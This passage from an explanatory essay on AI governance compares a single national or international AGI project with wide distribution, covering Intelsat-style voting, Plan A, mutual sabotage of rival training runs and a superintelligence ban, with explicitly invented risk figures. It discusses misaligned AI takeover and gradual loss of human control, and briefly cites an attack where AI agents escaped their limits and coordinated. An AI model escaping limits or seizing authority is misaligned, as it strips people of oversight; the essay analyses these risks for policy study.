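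An authority with no rivals could avoid some of this drift. It wouldn't have to automate its army to keep up with another country, and it could reserve farmland and water for people even if machines could use them more profitably. Critch thinks factories that endlessly build more factories may be more likely when many powers compete than when one rules. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, where a single laboratory dominates AI and its trustworthy researchers resist the temptations of power and make all their systems safe.

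But central control wouldn't make people necessary again. An authority with a superintelligence would need their taxes and military service even less than competing governments would, so their welfare would depend almost entirely on whether it chose to look after them.

Some drift could also continue inside the authority. Departments might compete for money and influence, and those that handed more decisions to AI might win. If the leaders relied on AI for advice about everything, their aims could gradually change, with no independent government to show them an alternative. So although the authority would have the most power to set society's direction, it might not keep to the one it had chosen.

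Countries could instead agree on a few common limits, such as protecting the land and water that people need and banning AI from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would need international coordination, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI on its own could fall behind. The body that enforced the limits would need enough power to stop a country from breaking them. People would keep some influence over this body if human representatives had to vote to renew its budget and human staff had to carry out its orders, although it would work more slowly than a fully automated one.

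## Comparing whole arrangements, with numbers

Governments and companies choose among specific arrangements, each of which centralizes some things and distributes others. A government can set up a national project, license a few developers or sign a treaty, and a company can publish its model's weights.

### One project, national or shared

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Such a programme would put a country's best researchers and much of its computing power under one organisation, with government security and one set of safety rules. One danger is that a few officials would control it. Another is that rival countries would have to guess what it could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles,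 so two governments could look at the same project, disagree about who was ahead, and both go to war expecting to win. The paper also finds that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so a project founded to beat China might start the race.

Sharing the project among countries would make it harder for any one of them to abuse it. One common model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. But CERN publishes its results, and doing the same would be reckless for a project whose main product could help someone build a weapon. AGI would also be worth far more commercially than particle physics.

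Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different model. Intelsat was the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but a shared system better served its aim of beating the Soviet Union in the contest for world opinion. In 1964 it signed quick interim agreements with its allies that gave it 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, and from 1973 the permanent agreements capped its share of the votes at 40%.

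This is an encouraging example of a powerful country giving up control on schedule. But it gave up control of a telephone and television network, while its army kept separate satellites. A government might be much less willing to keep such a promise about superintelligence.

The philosopher Will MacAskill has worked out an "Intelsat for AGI" for Forethought. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire existing AI companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of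 two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could take the model for itself.

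MacAskill tentatively thinks this is the best feasible plan, but he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. China may be a bigger problem. It could join later but would not be a founder, and its government might see a monopoly shared by America and its allies as much like an American one. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down. MacAskill accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, but the founders would have made the danger worse if they didn't use their lead to slow down.

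Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a more modest version. The project would monopolize only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that does AI research, and let others develop helpful ones such as forecasting. This would give companies less reason to oppose the project, provided the two kinds of capability can be separated.

Governments could also have a single project train only base models, which competing companies would adapt and sell. This would avoid a domestic race to train ever larger models, but all the companies' products would inherit the base models' flaws, so they would be poor checks on one another. The companies might also hesitate to criticize the project because their entire business would depend on it.

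### Several developers, or several powers

Governments could instead let several companies develop AI under the same rules. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, test new models before staff used them for research, and have the authority to stop a training run. But the evaluators would depend on the company for information and might come to share its outlook. Whoever sets the rules could also favour one company.

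To keep the leader from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests adding a rule that the leader must sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so the rule would cover even a secret hundredfold gain in efficiency, like the one Zuckerberg worries about, provided the evaluators could detect it.

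The most detailed plan of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Existing companies would keep training models, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raised together, and would publish their methods so that competitors could catch up. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause at about the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence would follow around 2040.

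Scott Alexander, who wrote the parable of the Model T bomb and some of the plan's text, discusses the plan's risks in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander worries more that the deal would collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026.

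A collapse could be worse than never having had a deal, because both countries would have kept building chips during it. They might start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. For example, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The idea is ingenious, but it's hard to imagine Congress approving it.

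Plan A also changes at the end. Once people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, the plan would give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. If that confidence was mistaken, people might not be able to take the authority back.

Rival powers might restrain one another even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps it. They therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. Because every state expects this, none tries to get decisively ahead.

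Hendrycks and his co-authors, one of whom is now Meta's chief AI officer, think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They propose that states keep it stable by announcing how they would respond to a threatening project, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They also want tight control of chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists. Their strategy would therefore spread power among a few states and deny it to most other people.

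It isn't clear that this threat would be credible enough to deter anyone. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either superpower would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although governments might risk it if they could see an intelligence explosion under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, adds that the threat works only if key people on both sides already believe in it. The threat would also weaken as better chips and algorithms made projects easier to hide. And each country would want AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power. But the paper accepts that an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

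Publishing the weights of every frontier model would do the most to give everyone access. No company could cut off its customers, and independent researchers could search each model for secret loyalties. But nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to help people make pathogens. Open weights would also undermine most of the other arrangements, because kill switches and limits on how people run a model work only on computers that somebody can inspect.

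### Banning superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would rather not build superintelligence, at least until people know how to do it safely. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks this combination. For example, a system could be far better than any chemist at designing drugs, as long as it did little else and people decided what to do with the results.

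Governments would cap the computing power used to train or run any AI system, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of safer tools would get legal protection. Developers would also need extensive proof of safety before building the most dangerous systems. Hospitals, schools and small businesses could still use AI widely, so this arrangement would keep much of what people like about distribution.

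The distinction between a tool and an agent would be hard to enforce. Customers pay for systems that act on their own, as Gwern predicted, and Drexler's theory suggests that many limited services could together do whatever a superintelligent agent could. Aguirre's cap on running AI would help, but better algorithms would gradually let people do more within the same cap. Weaker AI could still help a government watch its citizens or a criminal break into a bank.

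A ban would need international enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty and describes its drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that the treaty would probably be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They also say that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

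### Five routes to catastrophe

No arrangement is best against every danger, so comparing them means weighing one danger against another. The example below compares two simple cases, a single project and wide distribution, across five routes to existential catastrophe. The ten risk figures, one for each route in each case, are invented.

| Route to catastrophe | Single project | Wide distribution |
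|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 10% | 12% |
| People use AI to seize permanent power | 12% | 3% |
| A small group misuses AI | 1% | 8% |
| Powers go to war | 4% | 4% |
| People gradually lose control | 3% | 8% |
| **Total, if the routes are independent** | **27.0%** | **30.6%** |

The chance of avoiding every catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. For the single project, that is 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.730, which leaves a total risk of 27.0%. With these numbers, the single project is somewhat safer, even though it is four times as likely to end in permanent dictatorship.

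Now suppose that the distributed world gets much better at preventing misuse, without changing who builds or owns the AI. DNA companies screen their orders, buildings filter their air, and defenders get dangerous capabilities first. If these measures cut the risk of misuse from 8% to 2%, the total risk for distribution falls to 26.1%, and distribution becomes the safer choice.

### How easily the ranking reverses

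Several other changes would have the same effect. The next table shows how much each risk would have to change, with the other nine held fixed, for the two totals to be equal.

| Route to catastrophe | Single project's risk would have to rise to | Distribution's risk would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 14.5% | 7.4% |
| People use AI to seize permanent power | 16.4% | Not enough even at zero |
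| A small group misuses AI | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Powers go to war | 8.8% | Not enough even at zero |
| People gradually lose control | 7.9% | 3.2% |

The risk of dictatorship under a single project would have to rise only from 12% to a little over 16%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented kind of dictatorship that precisely. Someone who trusted the project's checks and balances might say 5%, and someone who expected its leaders to ignore them might say 30%.

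Several small errors can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the single project's risks of dictatorship and war are each one percentage point higher than in the first table, and distribution's risks of takeover, misuse and gradual loss of control are each one point lower. The totals are then 28.6% for the single project and 28.3% for distribution.

On the other hand, the table shows that supporters of distribution would do little good by working more on preventing dictatorship. In this example, distribution's risk of dictatorship is already only 3%, so eliminating it would still leave a total risk of 28.5%. Supporters would do better to work on pathogens, alignment or keeping people useful.

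The totals also count every existential catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is less bad than extinction should give the single project's 12% less weight, or more weight if they think tyranny could be worse.

### When the routes are linked

The five routes probably aren't independent. For example, a weak government might fail to stop both a coup and an engineered pandemic. As with the ten AI systems that shared a flaw, this kind of link lowers the total risk when any one failure is fatal. The total is lowest, at 12% for both arrangements, if the smaller risks occur only in circumstances where the largest one does too. The totals are highest, at 30% and 35%, if no two catastrophes ever occur in the same circumstances. Distribution could be safer even with the same ten risks if the links were strong under distribution but weak under a single project.

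Links between risks can also raise the total, because a smaller crisis may make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a national project has an even chance of provoking a confrontation with China. The confrontation doesn't become a catastrophic war, but it leads the project to rush its work, which doubles the project's risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 20%. The average risk of takeover is then 15%, and the project's total rises from 27.0% to 31.0%. Distribution would now be slightly safer than the project if it caused no similar confrontation. The original table would not show this increase, because the risk of war is still 4%.

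Each figure in the table also depends on several events happening in sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the first failure from its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the others. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can escape their limits and work together, but it is little evidence of whether people could recover from a much larger attack. A 10% risk might consist of four steps that each have about a 56% chance of happening once the previous one has. Someone who thought each step had a 70% chance would put the risk at 24%.

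Sienicki and Sienicki decline to combine the routes into one equation or to estimate the probability of extinction. A worked example is still useful because it shows which assumptions affect the answer. But 27.0% is not reliable enough to quote as a forecast, because the ten risks behind it could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The decimal place is included only to help readers check the arithmetic.

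### What forecasters have published

No published forecast or expert survey appears to estimate existential risk under both centralized and distributed development. The closest comparison is Davidson and Hadshar's essay on Western AGI projects, which weighs the two options qualitatively. They say they haven't modelled how the risks trade off.

In the interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If he is right, Plan A would greatly reduce the danger. But he helped design the plan, and other forecasters might disagree with both estimates.

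The proposal also puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 5% to 20%. The risk if a plan succeeds can therefore be very different from the risk of attempting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if nobody attempts a deal and 15% if a deal succeeds, and that an attempt has a 10% chance of success. If failure does no harm, attempting the deal lowers the risk to 28.5%. If a failed attempt raises the risk to 32%, perhaps because governments neglected simpler safety rules while they negotiated, the overall risk of attempting the deal is 30.3%, slightly worse than not trying.

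A good survey would describe a few arrangements in detail, including how well each is run, and ask experts about each route to catastrophe separately. Two experts might then find that they agree about takeover and disagree only about dictatorship. A single question about whether AI should be centralized would miss this, and experts might answer it with different arrangements in mind, such as an accountable international project or a president's private army.

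### Judging a new proposal

These questions apply to any new proposal, and their order matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly does the proposal spread, what does it leave concentrated, and what would probably happen without it?
2. Who could stop the most capable AI system, and who could stop those people if they abused that power?
3. How many things have to go wrong before the harm becomes irreversible, and could one shared cause make them all go wrong together?
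4. Which of the five routes does the proposal make more dangerous? If its supporters say none, they have probably missed one.
5. What does it rely on that may not last, such as a developer's lead, large data centres that inspectors can find, or trust between governments?
6. If it turns out to be a mistake, can people reverse it, and would they be worse off than before they tried it?
7. How likely is anyone to adopt it, and what would a failed attempt cost?
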